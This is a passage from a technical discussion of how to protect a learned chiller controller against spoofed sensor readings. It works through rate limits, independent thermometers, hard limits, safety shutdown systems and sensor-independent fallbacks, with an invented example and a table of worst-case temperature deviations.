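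A limit on the rate of change gives the defenders time. In an invented example, a chiller's setpoint is 44°F and a hard limit caps it at 52°F. An independent thermometer raises an alarm if the water is more than 1°F warmer than the gate's sensors report. Let *A* be this alarm limit, *v* the fastest rate at which the setpoint may rise, *T* the time between checks and *t* the time the response takes. If the false readings stay at 44°F, the water can be just under the alarm limit at one check and then warm at the full rate until the response to the next one. The deviation is therefore at most

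*A* + *v*(*T* + *t*),

or 8°F if that is smaller, because of the hard limit. With a response time of 10 minutes, this gives:

| Independent check | Rise limited to 2.4°F an hour | Rise limited to 6°F an hour | No rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 1.4°F | 2.0°F | 8°F |
| Every 30 minutes | 2.6°F | 5.0°F | 8°F |
| Every 2 hours | 6.2°F | 8°F | 8°F |
| None | 8°F | 8°F | 8°F |

If the building can tolerate 3°F, the slower rate with a check every 30 minutes is enough. Detection and response together may then take up to 50 minutes. Griffioen and colleagues calculate the same kind of deadline for plants with random disturbances, based on how long a plant can be under an undetected attack and still stay within its limits with a chosen probability. The defenders then have to restore trusted components at shorter intervals than that.

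The bound holds only if the attacker can't change the rate limit, the hard limit or the independent thermometer, the chiller's own sensor is accurate, and the chiller can hold its setpoint. If the chiller's sensor could also read 2°F low, the cap would be 2°F higher. A slow rate limit can be harmful in an emergency, so engineers might let the setpoint fall quickly but rise slowly, with a minimum setpoint to prevent freezing.

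A safety shutdown system puts a final limit on the harm an attacker can cause if it has its own sensor, logic and way to stop the equipment. It can stop a reactor at 180°C even if the gate's sensors read 150°C and all the networks classify the action as safe. If it shares the gate's temperature sensor, one false reading can defeat both. It responds only to what its sensors measure, so it would not prevent the compressor wear from frequent switching.

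A fallback that relies on the same false readings gives no protection either. If the master sensor reads 2°F low, a conventional controller that adjusts the chiller until that sensor reads 45°F will deliver 47°F water, even if the gate correctly vetoed the learned controller's action. Zhang's optimiser has this weakness because it receives the same state readings as the learned controller. A fixed chiller setpoint of 42°F would be less efficient, but it doesn't depend on the master sensor. Owners who follow the December 2025 guidance and keep a conventional or manual failsafe therefore need to check which sensors it uses.
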